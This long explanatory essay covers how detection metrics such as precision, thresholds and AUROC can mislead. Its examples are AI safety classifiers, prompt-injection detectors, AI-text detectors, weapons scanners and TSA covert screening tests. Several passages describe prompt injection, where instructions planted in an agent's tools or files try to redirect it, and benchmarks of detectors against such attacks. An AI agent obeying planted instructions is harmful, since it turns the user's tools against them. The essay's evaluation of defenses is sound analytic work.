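# Detection metrics and security theater in AI deployment

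## Detectors, error rates and security theater

A detector is any system, human or automated, that sorts items into threats and harmless things, such as a guard watching an X-ray screen or a spam filter. Organizations that put AI systems into use and are responsible for the results (deployers) now run detectors at several points around those systems. They rarely see a detector face a real attack, so they tend to judge it by a published figure, such as a detection rate, an accuracy, or a score on a standard test. How much protection the figure implies depends on what the tester counted, which items were tested, and what setting the detector used.

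Some detectors screen users' requests. Anthropic checks requests to its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for things like requests for help with a biological weapon. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, as Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Other detectors screen what an AI agent reads. An agent carries out tasks with tools such as email or a calendar. In an attack called prompt injection, anyone who can write a calendar entry can plant an instruction in it for the agent to obey. A detector placed between the tools and the agent drops text that looks like a planted instruction. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen such detectors. The two jobs can overlap. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's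 checks also cover files and web search results, so a user can trigger a block with text that somebody else wrote.

An AI text detector estimates whether a person or a chatbot wrote a passage. The American company Workado sold one to the public. The Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner used in schools, stadiums and hospitals. It senses the size, shape and composition of objects people carry and uses AI to tell weapons from laptops and water bottles.

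### Counting the errors

All four detectors can fail in the same two ways, by letting a threat through or by flagging something harmless. Suppose a detector screens 1,000 items, of which 100 are threats.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *miss rate* is the share of real threats that the detector lets through, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The *detection rate* is the share it catches, here 80%. Research papers mostly call this recall or the true-positive rate. The *false-alarm rate*, which papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

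*Precision* is the share of alarms that are real threats. The first column shows 80 real threats among 125 alarms, so precision is 64%. It depends on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are real threats (10% here), and it falls as threats get rarer even if the detector stays the same. *Accuracy* is the share of all items classified correctly, whether threats or not, which is 80 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 93.5%.

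A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate from the same test, since a detector can catch every attack by flagging every text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested Prompt-Guard-86M, a small model from Meta for finding planted instructions. The model caught 90% of the malicious texts but also flagged 69% of the harmless ones, which included ordinary documentation and how-to guides.

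### Moving the threshold

Most automated detectors produce a score for each item, and the *threshold* is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Whoever runs the detector can usually move it. Here is the same invented detector, on the same 1,000 items, at three settings:

| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
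| Low | 95 | 5 | 270 | 30% | 26% | 72.5% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 45 | 5% | 64% | 93.5% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 9 | 1% | 85% | 94.1% |

The detector is the same in every row, and the operator has only traded misses against false alarms by changing the threshold. Accuracy is highest in the bottom row, even though half of the threats get through, because harmless items outnumber threats nine to one and the detector flags almost none of them at the high threshold.

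A high accuracy score can also hide a high rate of false positives. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, trained the same type of language model on two different collections of text and tested both versions on short news articles, 1,199 written by people and 3,597 by AI. The first version caught nearly all the AI articles but flagged 43% of the human ones. The second caught 48% of the AI articles and flagged only one human article. The first version's accuracy works out to about 89%, compared with 61% for the second, because three quarters of the test articles were written by AI. A school that chose the first version for its higher accuracy would falsely accuse more than two in five honest writers.

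A school using Evolv's scanners faced the trade-off after a student carried a seven-inch knife past one in October 2022 and stabbed another student with it, according to a complaint the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought in November 2024. School officials then raised the sensitivity, which amounts to lowering the threshold, and the false-alarm rate doubled to 50%, Gizmodo reported from the court filing. At that setting, a scanner stops half of the people who aren't carrying a weapon, so staff still have to search many bags by hand.

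AI companies make the same choice but have more freedom, since a false alarm denies a user an answer rather than holding up a queue. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted the complaints.

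Some developers first decide what rate of false alarms they can tolerate, then set the detector's threshold to match. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's filters against requests for weapons information, compared two rival systems this way. Before testing them against attacks, the team set their thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final system in the study flagged 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier generation. Both figures describe the burden on ordinary users but don't measure misses, for which the team ran separate attack tests.

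A better detector can reduce false alarms without increasing misses, so a drop in false alarms doesn't always mean that the threshold moved. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, and the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The company said it had checked that the new classifier still generally flags dangerous content, but it gave no miss rate from before or after the change. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from looser rules.

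### Attack success rate

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim against a defended system. It can differ a great deal from the detector's miss rate, because an agent may read a planted instruction that the detector missed and ignore it. Some researchers nevertheless use the term to mean the miss rate. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, for example, uses it for the fraction of malicious texts that the detector fails to flag.

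Repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to get past a detector. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, has separate rates for success on the first attempt and success on any attempt. If a detector missed 20% of attempts and attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would get at least one past it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so 89% is only an illustration. To interpret an attack success rate, a reader needs to know how many tries the attacker had and whether "success" meant getting past the filter or getting the agent to do what the attacker wanted.

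### AUROC

Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%.

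*ARB* (2026), a benchmark for AI-text detectors, equivalently defines the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen threat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. One public AI-text detector did worse than chance on Kazakh, scoring 0.292 in the tests of *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), which means that it tended to rate human writing as more machine-like than machine writing.

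AUROC gives every false-alarm rate equal weight, whether or not a deployer would use it, a fault that *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) also points out for AI-text detection. Joining the three settings in the table above with straight lines, and extending the line to the corners of the graph, gives an AUROC of about 0.93. Nearly three quarters of that area lies at false-alarm rates above 30%, where few deployers would ever work. A busy deployer probably wants a rate below 1%, a range that makes up a hundredth of the graph's width. A detector could catch nothing in that range and still reach an AUROC of 0.99.

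Liu tested a detector called Sheltron on AgentDojo, a simulated set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. When Liu also gave Sheltron the user's original request, its AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. A deployer who relied on AUROC would include the request and catch less than half as many attacks at that false-alarm rate. Sheltron's makers do not document this use, so the result is better evidence about the metric than about the product. AUROC also does not measure precision, the share of alarms that are correct. As threats become rarer, precision falls while AUROC stays the same, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows for tools that predict violence.

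Each of these rates is estimated from a limited sample. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the sampling. Liu found that a detector called PIGuard raised a false alarm in 59.8% of 97 harmless agent tasks, with an interval of 51% to 70%. That interval accounts for random variation in sampling such tasks, but not for the possibility that a deployer's tasks are of a different kind.

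### Feeling secure and being secure

The American security writer Bruce Schneier coined the term *security theater* in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003). His later essays build on a distinction between actual security, which depends on the odds of various threats and how far a countermeasure lowers them, and the feeling of security. People can have either without the other.

*Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines security theater by its effect, which is to make the public feel safer without improving its actual security. One of its examples is the National Guard soldiers posted in American airports after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with no bullets in their guns. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines it by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". Schneier allows there that a little of it can be worthwhile when people are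 more frightened than the facts warrant.

A detector whose makers sincerely believe in it isn't security theater if the term is defined by purpose, but it may well be if the term is defined by effect. The effect matters more to a deployer, because an honest vendor can sell a filter that stops very little. Security theater is therefore best defined as measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safer, regardless of intent.

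Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, argued that people's feeling of security comes to match reality when they have enough good and bad examples to judge by and not too much emotion in the way. Many burglars soon test a new burglar alarm, and people can tell from crime rates whether it works. If a country installs an antiterrorism system and has no attacks before or after, nobody can tell whether the system did anything. He added that some people manipulate the feeling of security for their own gain.

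An AI detector's false alarms are easier to notice than its misses. Someone sees a false alarm immediately, when a user gets a refusal or a guard opens a bag and finds a water bottle, but a miss often goes unnoticed or comes to light months later. New York's police tried Evolv scanners in the subway in the summer of 2024 and reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The trial gives no miss rate, because the police could hardly have known how many weapons the scanners missed without searching every passenger by hand. Airports measure misses with covert tests, which send mock weapons past screeners who don't know about the test, and the results have often been dismal.

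### How a figure can reassure without protecting

When experience doesn't show people how well a detector works, a published figure can inform them instead. But the figure can make people feel more secure without protecting them better if it is false, if it is true but comes from the wrong test, or if it is true but readers misuse it.

Evolv is an example of the first, if the FTC's allegations are right. The FTC alleged that the company advertised a scanner that would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. Ferguson (2024) summarized the complaint in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*: at average sensitivity the scanner did not reliably find guns and knives, and at higher sensitivity false alarms eliminated much of its advantage over a metal detector. If so, no single threshold achieved both things Evolv advertised. The proposed settlement barred Evolv from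 misrepresenting what its scanners can detect.

An accurate benchmark result can mislead when the benchmark differs from the system being protected. At a 1% false-alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu traced the gap to PIGuard's training data, which contained 1,116 examples in BIPIA's format. The 95.1% figure is sound, but a team that relied on it when choosing PIGuard to guard an agent like AgentDojo's would have almost no protection at that false-alarm rate.

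Workado advertised its text detector as 98% accurate for all kinds of text, but testing found 53% accuracy on general text, which the FTC compared to a coin toss. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the underlying model had been tuned only for academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. A 98% claim limited to academic papers, if Workado had evidence for it, would have been true but would not have covered that marketing copy.

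When readers misuse a metric, it is harder to say who is at fault. The New York police gave the subway scanners' false-positive rate as 4.29%, which is 118 false alarms out of 2,749 scans. An article from Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, gave it as 90%, which is 118 out of 130 alarms. Both calculations are correct. The police figure is close to the false-alarm rate defined above, and the Roosevelt House figure is one minus the precision. A transit official who hears only "4%" may conclude that an alarm is nearly always right, when about nine in ten were wrong.

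A carefully worded claim about an AI safeguard can also become overstated when shortened. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that a new classifier blocked one technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards in over 99% of cases. A deployer who shortens this to "blocks 99% of attacks" is claiming something Anthropic did not. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it expected people to find more ways past its safeguards and that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

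## What covert tests of airport screening found

In ordinary operation, nobody can count the threats that the machines and screeners at an airport checkpoint miss. US screeners found nearly 23,000 firearms during the 1990s, according to *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The yearly number fell from 2,994 in 1994 to 1,515 in 1998, but we can't tell from these counts whether fewer passengers were carrying guns or screeners were missing more of them. A covert test can measure the miss rate directly because the testers know how many threats they sent through.

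### Tests before 2001

Until late 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversaw screening, and airlines mostly hired security companies to do it. FAA agents tested screeners by posing as passengers and carrying test objects in their bags or on their bodies. In 1978 screeners missed 13% of the objects hidden in carry-on bags, which both the FAA and the airlines considered "significant and alarming". GAO's *Aviation Security* (1987) reported that screeners missed 496 objects in 2,419 tests at major airports, or about 20%. Regional detection rates ranged from 34% to 99%. Given what GAO learned decades later about local testing, the 99% may have resulted from screeners anticipating the tests rather than from excellent screening.

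Many of the FAA's tests used guns and other standard objects, which are fairly easy to spot. The FAA could fine an airline up to $11,000 when a screener missed one. Agents also carried simulated bombs, which are harder to find, but the FAA considered those tests training and fined nobody for failing them.

The FAA began keeping its test results secret in 1997, so GAO's 2000 report gives no current miss rate. But it describes a joint test in which the FAA and one foreign country used the same procedures and objects, and the foreign screeners detected objects at more than twice the American rate. Since no detection rate can exceed 100%, the American screeners in that test must have caught fewer than half. In September 2001, just after the attacks, GAO's *Aviation Security* testimony to Congress added that detection fell significantly as tests came closer to what a terrorist would try.

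The FAA also managed to report progress while its screeners were getting worse. One of its official goals was a higher detection rate for objects in carry-on bags, and it pooled standard objects and simulated bombs into a single rate. In fiscal 1999 its agents ran proportionally more of the easy tests than the year before. The real figures are secret, but invented ones show the effect:

| | Standard objects caught | Simulated bombs caught | Combined |
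|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Year 2 | 608 of 800 (76%) | 72 of 200 (36%) | 680 of 1,000 (68%) |

Both detection rates fall by four points, yet the combined rate rises by eight. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it didn't require dishonesty. FAA officials told GAO that agents chose their own test objects and that security officials hadn't been aware of the shift. GAO recommended a separate goal for each kind of object. The FAA disagreed, saying the Transportation Department was trying to limit its number of goals.

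In September 2026, a former FAA special agent argued in CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* that the September 11 attacks should never have happened because the government knew about the vulnerabilities. GAO's reports show that the government knew screening was weak, but miss rates for guns and mock bombs can't establish whether better screening would have stopped those hijackers.

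### Official findings and leaks after 2001

In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), now part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to take over airport screening. By September 2003 the TSA had covertly tested only 1% of its nearly 50,000 screeners, according to a GAO study cited in Government Executive's *TSA falls short in evaluating aviation security programs* (2003).

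In 2006, screeners at airports in Los Angeles and Chicago missed fake bombs carried by agents in more than 60% of tests, according to an internal TSA report that later became public. SecurityInfoWatch reported the figure along with a complaint from Bennie Thompson, then chairman of the House homeland security committee, that the agency was wasting money on tests whose results it didn't use. The figure covers only two cities, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the country.

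The best-known result was leaked to ABC News, which reported in June 2015 that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Its sources were officials briefed on classified tests by the DHS inspector general (the department's internal watchdog). The official account contains no numbers. In *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016), his testimony to a Senate committee, the inspector general said that the results were classified Secret and that he could describe them only as "troubling and disappointing". He attributed the vulnerabilities to both technology failures and human error. At a 2015 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a speaker quoted another of his statements, that "it would be misleading to minimize the rigor of our testing".

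If the leak is right, screeners detected 3 of 70 threats, or 4.3%. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval is about 0.9% to 12%. Even at the top of that range, screeners would miss 88% of such attempts, so bad luck doesn't explain the result.

But the interval covers only chance variation in repeating the same kind of attempt, with similar testers and items, at similar places. It also assumes that the attempts were independent, but attempts at one airport share the same supervisors and scanners. To extend the result to all of the roughly 440 airports where the TSA oversees screening, the inspector general would have needed to choose airports at random, and the numbers 67 and 70 don't show whether he did. Results can vary a great deal by place, as the regional spread of 1987 suggests. The attempts also weren't a sample of the threats that screeners normally meet. Roth's office designed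 the round to probe both screeners and the software that marks suspicious areas on a body scan.

The official finding from the next round of tests, in 2017, again gave no figures. According to International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*, the inspector general reported vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures. An unnamed source told ABC News that the failure rate was around 80%. The change from 96% to 80% may not reflect an improvement, because the source gave no number of attempts and the public doesn't know whether the testers used comparable items in both years.

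The public record is sparse and old. The most recent national miss rate in GAO's public reports of 2000, 2016 and 2019 is 20%, from 1987. The higher miss rates reported since then come from an internal document from 2006 and from people who spoke to reporters about classified work.

### Outsiders ran the same tests and screeners did worse

The TSA also ran covert tests of its own screeners, and by 2015 it had begun to doubt the results. Since 2007, TSA managers at each airport had recruited people to carry prohibited items through local checkpoints, for a national total of about 6,500 tests a year. Headquarters noticed that some airports had suspiciously high detection rates compared with others on the same tests, so it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports.

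GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reported that the contractor's results differed from the local ones at most of the 40 airports, and that screeners did worse against the contractor's testers. The TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates were probably higher than screeners' real performance. The size of the gap is classified.

It seems unlikely that screeners got worse between the local tests and the contractor's later ones. In 2015, the TSA responded to the inspector general's findings by giving its screeners eight hours of extra training on threats and equipment. About 98% had completed it by the end of September, and the contractor finished its first round of tests in October. If the training had any effect, it should have improved screeners' results in the contractor's tests.

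TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't been covert. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers whom screeners wouldn't recognize. One airport relied on whichever state and local government employees and customs officers were available. A smaller airport had few TSA staff who were unknown to the screeners, so it used new hires, National Guard members and FBI personnel.

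The TSA kept the contractor on for another six months, and officials then told GAO that the gap had shrunk. They credited more frequent communication with the airports' security directors about the contractor's findings. They may be right that local tests improved, but the smaller gap alone isn't enough to establish that, because it could also mean that screeners had learned to expect the contractor.

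The TSA also tests screeners without undercover testers, using its Threat Image Projection system. The system inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the operator reports it. It tests only how well operators read X-ray images, not pat-downs or body scans. Nearly 14% of airports sent headquarters no results for fiscal 2013, and the TSA had no process for checking that every airport reported.

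### Headquarters teams and airport teams

In 2016 the TSA rebuilt its local testing so it could routinely check the results. About 80 airport teams continued to run tests at their own checkpoints, while six traveling teams, with about 30 TSA staff in total, repeated some of the same scenarios. A scenario specifies the threat item, where the tester hides it, and whether it goes through on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag or in checked baggage. Program managers expected the two groups to get similar national detection rates. They took a large gap as evidence of a problem with the airports' tests, because screeners were less likely to recognize the traveling testers, who also had more training in covert work.

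GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the headquarters and airport teams using about 12,000 tests from fiscal 2017 and about 3,600 from the first half of fiscal 2018. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners caught a smaller share of the headquarters teams' items than of the airport teams' items, both on the body and in carry-on bags. The TSA had set a maximum acceptable gap in percentage points, which is secret. The actual gap exceeded that limit in all three periods, though it had generally narrowed by the last.

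GAO's staff also went to watch. Screeners passed every airport-run test that they observed and failed many of the headquarters-run ones.

At one airport, the TSA official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, which may have warned the screeners. The auditors learned that this was routine. At another airport, a screener said that colleagues often knew about a test because officials hid the threat in the same bag every time. PIGuard has a similar advantage on the BIPIA benchmark, whose format was in its training data. Such scores partly measure familiarity with the test, which won't help a screener catch a real attacker who brings a different bag.

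The test items varied too. Headquarters sent each airport team instructions and a kit with some of the parts, such as a simulated explosive, and the team obtained the rest. TSA officials said that differences in how a team builds the device and packs the bag can make the threat easier or harder to find. If these differences were random, they would raise detection rates at some airports and lower them at others, so they wouldn't explain a gap that went the same way in all three periods. They could explain it if local teams tended to make the threats easier to find.

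The evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence for the gap. GAO visited five airports and said only that the practices may contribute to the gap. Some of the gap GAO found could also come from differences between airports, because its rate for the airport teams included any airport in the country that had run the scenario, while the TSA's own calculation used only airports that both groups had tested. However, TSA officials, who had their own matched figures, acknowledged the gap and said they were working on it.

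The traveling testers' extra training may also have made them better smugglers. In that case, their skill would partly explain why screeners caught them less often, and neither group's detection rate would be the "true" one. Which rate a security director should care about depends on how skilled the attackers are likely to be.

A larger sample would not have fixed this. A detection rate from 12,000 independent tests has a 95% confidence interval that extends less than one percentage point on either side, but if screeners know that a test is under way, the interval is centered on a number that is too high. A security director may therefore learn more from seventy attempts by strangers than from thousands by colleagues.

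The headquarters testers were TSA employees, many of them screeners, yet they recorded lower detection rates than local teams did. A tester therefore doesn't have to come from outside the organization to find problems that a local team misses. It may be enough that the people at the checkpoint don't know the tester and haven't been warned. The contractor and the inspector general were more independent, which matters for other reasons, such as who decides what to publish.

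Checked-baggage tests were an exception and consistently met the TSA's criterion. This is probably because a machine measures the contents of each bag and raises the alarm itself, and no tester walks past the screeners. Meeting the criterion means only that the two groups' rates were close, so both could have been high or both low.

From fiscal 2018 the TSA graded airport security directors partly on keeping the gap within the limit, which gave them a reason to run local tests more honestly. But the program notified each director before testing began, even for headquarters tests, so a director could in principle have narrowed the gap by letting screeners find out that headquarters testers were coming. This weakness in the design isn't evidence that any director exploited it.

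### The figure that reached the budget office

Every quarter the TSA told the White House Office of Management and Budget what percentage of threat items screeners had detected at checkpoints and in checked baggage. It took this figure from the airport teams' tests, whose checkpoint results had not met the TSA's own quality criterion. The agency also had figures from its headquarters teams, which were lower and probably more accurate. TSA managers acknowledged to GAO that the budget office needed more reliable results. In October 2018 the agency told the budget office that it was assessing the quality of the data, and it expected to have new measures by fiscal 2020.

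The budget office could hardly have spotted the problem from the percentage alone. Each airport ran its tests and counted its catches, so the percentage could be arithmetically correct and still overstate how well screeners would do against a stranger.

The measure also had a gap in coverage. Program managers chose the scenarios mainly by professional judgment, without using the TSA's formal risk assessment or classified intelligence. The 2016 risk assessment listed 20 attack scenarios involving the expedited lanes for pre-approved travelers. Only one of the 30 scenarios the program tested in fiscal 2017 used such a lane. The headquarters and airport teams drew on the same list, which covered at most one of those 20 scenarios. Even perfect agreement between the teams would therefore have revealed little about the other 19.

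The TSA's records of why screeners failed were also poor. After each miss, a tester had to choose one of three root causes: the screener didn't know the procedure, performed it badly, or didn't take it seriously enough. In the failures GAO observed, testers chose one cause far more often than the others, and they told the auditors they chose it by default after ruling out the other two. A manager who used those records to plan training would have been relying partly on the testers' default choice.

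A separate TSA office, Inspection, ran fewer tests with more care. For one scenario in fiscal 2016, it carried out 280 tests at randomly selected larger airports. Its staff built the threat items centrally and told each airport's security director about the testing only immediately before it started. They tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because they had found no reliable way to stop the news from spreading once one checkpoint knew. GAO judged the resulting information to be of good quality, but the detection rates are classified.

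### What happened to the findings

A covert test protects passengers only if somebody acts on the result. In 2015 the TSA set up a process to make sure its offices dealt with the vulnerabilities they discovered. Its Inspection office submitted nine, but GAO reported that none had been formally resolved through that process by September 2018.

The TSA had closed one of the nine vulnerabilities after two years, because the responsible office changed a policy in response to Inspection's interim findings. The other eight were still open after between four months and two and a half years, though some had interim fixes. Only three of the nine directly concerned the screening of passengers and bags. But the process had no deadlines for fixes, and it took between four and seven months for an office to take responsibility for three of the vulnerabilities. TSA officials blamed changes in leadership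 and staff, and the number of offices involved in a complicated fix.

Some tests led to changes. In early 2016 TSA analysts combined covert-test results from several sources and found that X-ray operators struggled with certain kinds of objects. The agency piloted new procedures, including having passengers take electronics larger than a phone out of their bags. Detection improved, and the TSA adopted the procedures nationwide. Roth told senators in 2016 that he was satisfied with the agency's response to his 2015 tests, although 21 of 22 corrective actions were still open.

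The inspector general's most recent known round of covert tests went worse. It took place in 2025, the year the TSA began letting passengers keep their shoes on, and raised concern that the scanners weren't good enough at detecting threats in footwear for the new policy. On August 26, Roth's successor, Joseph Cuffari, sent the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, an urgent notice about the problem, known as a Seven-Day Letter, according to a statement from Senator Tammy Duckworth on Capitol Releases.

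On September 18 the department restricted the key finding to 13 people, as CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 from internal correspondence. They were seven people at DHS, two in the inspector general's office, one in the Executive Office of the President and three members of Congress. None was a TSA leader, so the officials who would have had to fix the problem couldn't see the finding. Sharing it more widely required Noem's written permission.

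Cuffari issued the final report on November 1, 2025. Federal law and DHS policy gave the department 90 days to state whether it agreed with the recommendations and what it would do about them. Noem told lawmakers that the department had already carried them all out. On March 4, 2026, Cuffari wrote to the TSA's acting head that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this and that the recommendations remained "open and unresolved".

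DHS and TSA spokespeople called the report misleading, said the agencies had taken all the recommended steps, and cited more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the shoe policy had not made airports less safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. The number of tests doesn't support that claim without the detection rate. GAO's findings suggest that it also matters who carried the items and whether the screeners recognized them.

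WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its shoes-on policy* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Duckworth became the first lawmaker to call directly for a reversal of the policy. By then Markwayne Mullin had replaced Noem as secretary, and the report was still unanswered.

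## Reading a reported accuracy figure

The US budget office received one percentage from the TSA and had little means of checking it. A deployer who reads a vendor's figure for a detector starts out in much the same position but can usually ask for more. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong, and they are easiest to answer in this order:

1. What does the figure count?
2. At which threshold did the tester get it?
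3. On whose data?
4. How many real threats did the sample contain?
5. Who did the measuring?

### Accuracy of what

Suppose a vendor advertises a filter as 98% accurate, meaning it catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests. A deployer receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Harmless | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
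| Total | 20,096 | 979,904 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 20,096 alarms, 98 are real attacks, so precision is about 0.5%, or one attack in every 205 alarms. The vendor's claim is still true, since the filter also classifies 98% of all requests correctly. But a filter that flags nothing would misclassify only the 100 attacks, making it 99.99% accurate.

It therefore helps to work out what a useless detector would score on the same test. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a comparison of deepfake detectors, included a dummy detector that calls every item fake. If 80% of the items in a collection are fake, such a detector is 80% accurate.

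The argument about rare attacks comes from Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Intrusion detection software searches a computer system's activity records for signs of a break-in. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the quality of the test and forget how rare the threat is. Bayes' theorem gives the correct answer:

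precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. In the example b is 0.0001, so the detection rate has almost no weight and the false-alarm rate has nearly its full weight. If the filter caught every attack, precision would rise only from 0.49% to 0.50%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01%.

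Axelsson's example was a small office network that produces a million records and suffers two attempted break-ins a day, with each break-in affecting ten records. Even a detector that catches all of the affected records would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach the lower rate and still catch most intrusions.

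The figure of two break-ins a day was an assumption, and an AI deployer may not know the base rate either. Repeating the calculation with a range of guesses is still useful. If 10,000 of the million requests were attacks, rather than 100, a third of the same filter's alarms would be real.

When threats are rare, a detector can also look impressive if it is judged by the share of passed requests that are harmless. For the example filter, that share is 99.9998%, but it would be 99.99% with the filter switched off. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first number, and a customer would learn almost nothing about the filter from it.

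### What a lower threshold does to reviewers

A deployer who worries about the two missed attacks might lower the threshold. If the filter then catches 99 attacks and flags 5% of harmless requests, it raises 50,094 alarms, which is 29,998 more than before, and catches one more attack. If the million requests arrive in a day and each alarm takes a minute to check, the deployer needs about 104 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, up from 42.

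Those people would see one attack in about 500 alarms. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.8% of the time. Axelsson believed that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore alarms if precision was low, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. This was an opinion he did not test by experiment, but it matters if he was right. Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of the flagged attacks at the original threshold but 80% at the lower one, because they are busier and more bored. They would stop 88 attacks before the change and 79 after it, even though the filter had become more sensitive.

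Even when a vendor states the threshold and both error rates, the same threshold may produce different rates on other data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors facing new kinds of attack, describes an evaluation called Gate AI that checks for this. The evaluators fix one threshold that gives a low false-alarm rate, then test on a dataset kept out of training. If the false-alarm rate jumps on that dataset, a deployer can expect something similar on its own traffic.

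### Workado and the wrong kind of text

Workado's 98% accuracy claim failed because of whose data it relied on. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, describes how the company arrived at the number. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, had offered its AI Content Detector since at least November 2022 and added a $49 monthly subscription in September 2023. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard on its website, and said that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

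Workado's detector used a publicly released model that two students in Norway had built for a bachelor's thesis. They trained the model, RoBERTa-academic-detector, on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, gives an accuracy of 98.2% on abstracts of that kind. The page also lists related models that the students trained on Wikipedia text and on a mixture.

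The students had also tested the academic model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written text of this kind was 74.5%, and it caught 53.2% of the AI-written text. According to the FTC, Workado ran no tests on the marketing copy its customers submitted and relied only on the academic result.

In the complaint, 53% is a detection rate, the share of AI-written text that the model correctly identified. It does not measure how often the model accused human writers. The FTC used the figure more loosely when it announced the settlement in April 2025. Its consumer protection director said the product "did no better than a coin toss", and its press release gave 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content.

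The model probably did much better than a coin flip, which would flag half of the human passages as well as half of the AI-written ones. The complaint doesn't specify whether the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI passages. If they do, the model flagged about 53% of the AI passages and only about 4% of the human ones. It would still be a poor detector, because it missed almost half of the AI passages.

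The complaint's coin-toss comparison applies to a user who checks only AI-generated marketing copy to see whether it would pass as human. All of that user's texts are AI-written, so accuracy equals the detection rate, and "barely better than a coin toss" is fair. The FTC's case didn't depend on this comparison, because Workado claimed 98% accuracy for everyday text and the best available result was 74.5%.

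The press release also attributes the 53% figure to "independent testing". The testers were independent of Workado, but they were the students who had built the model.

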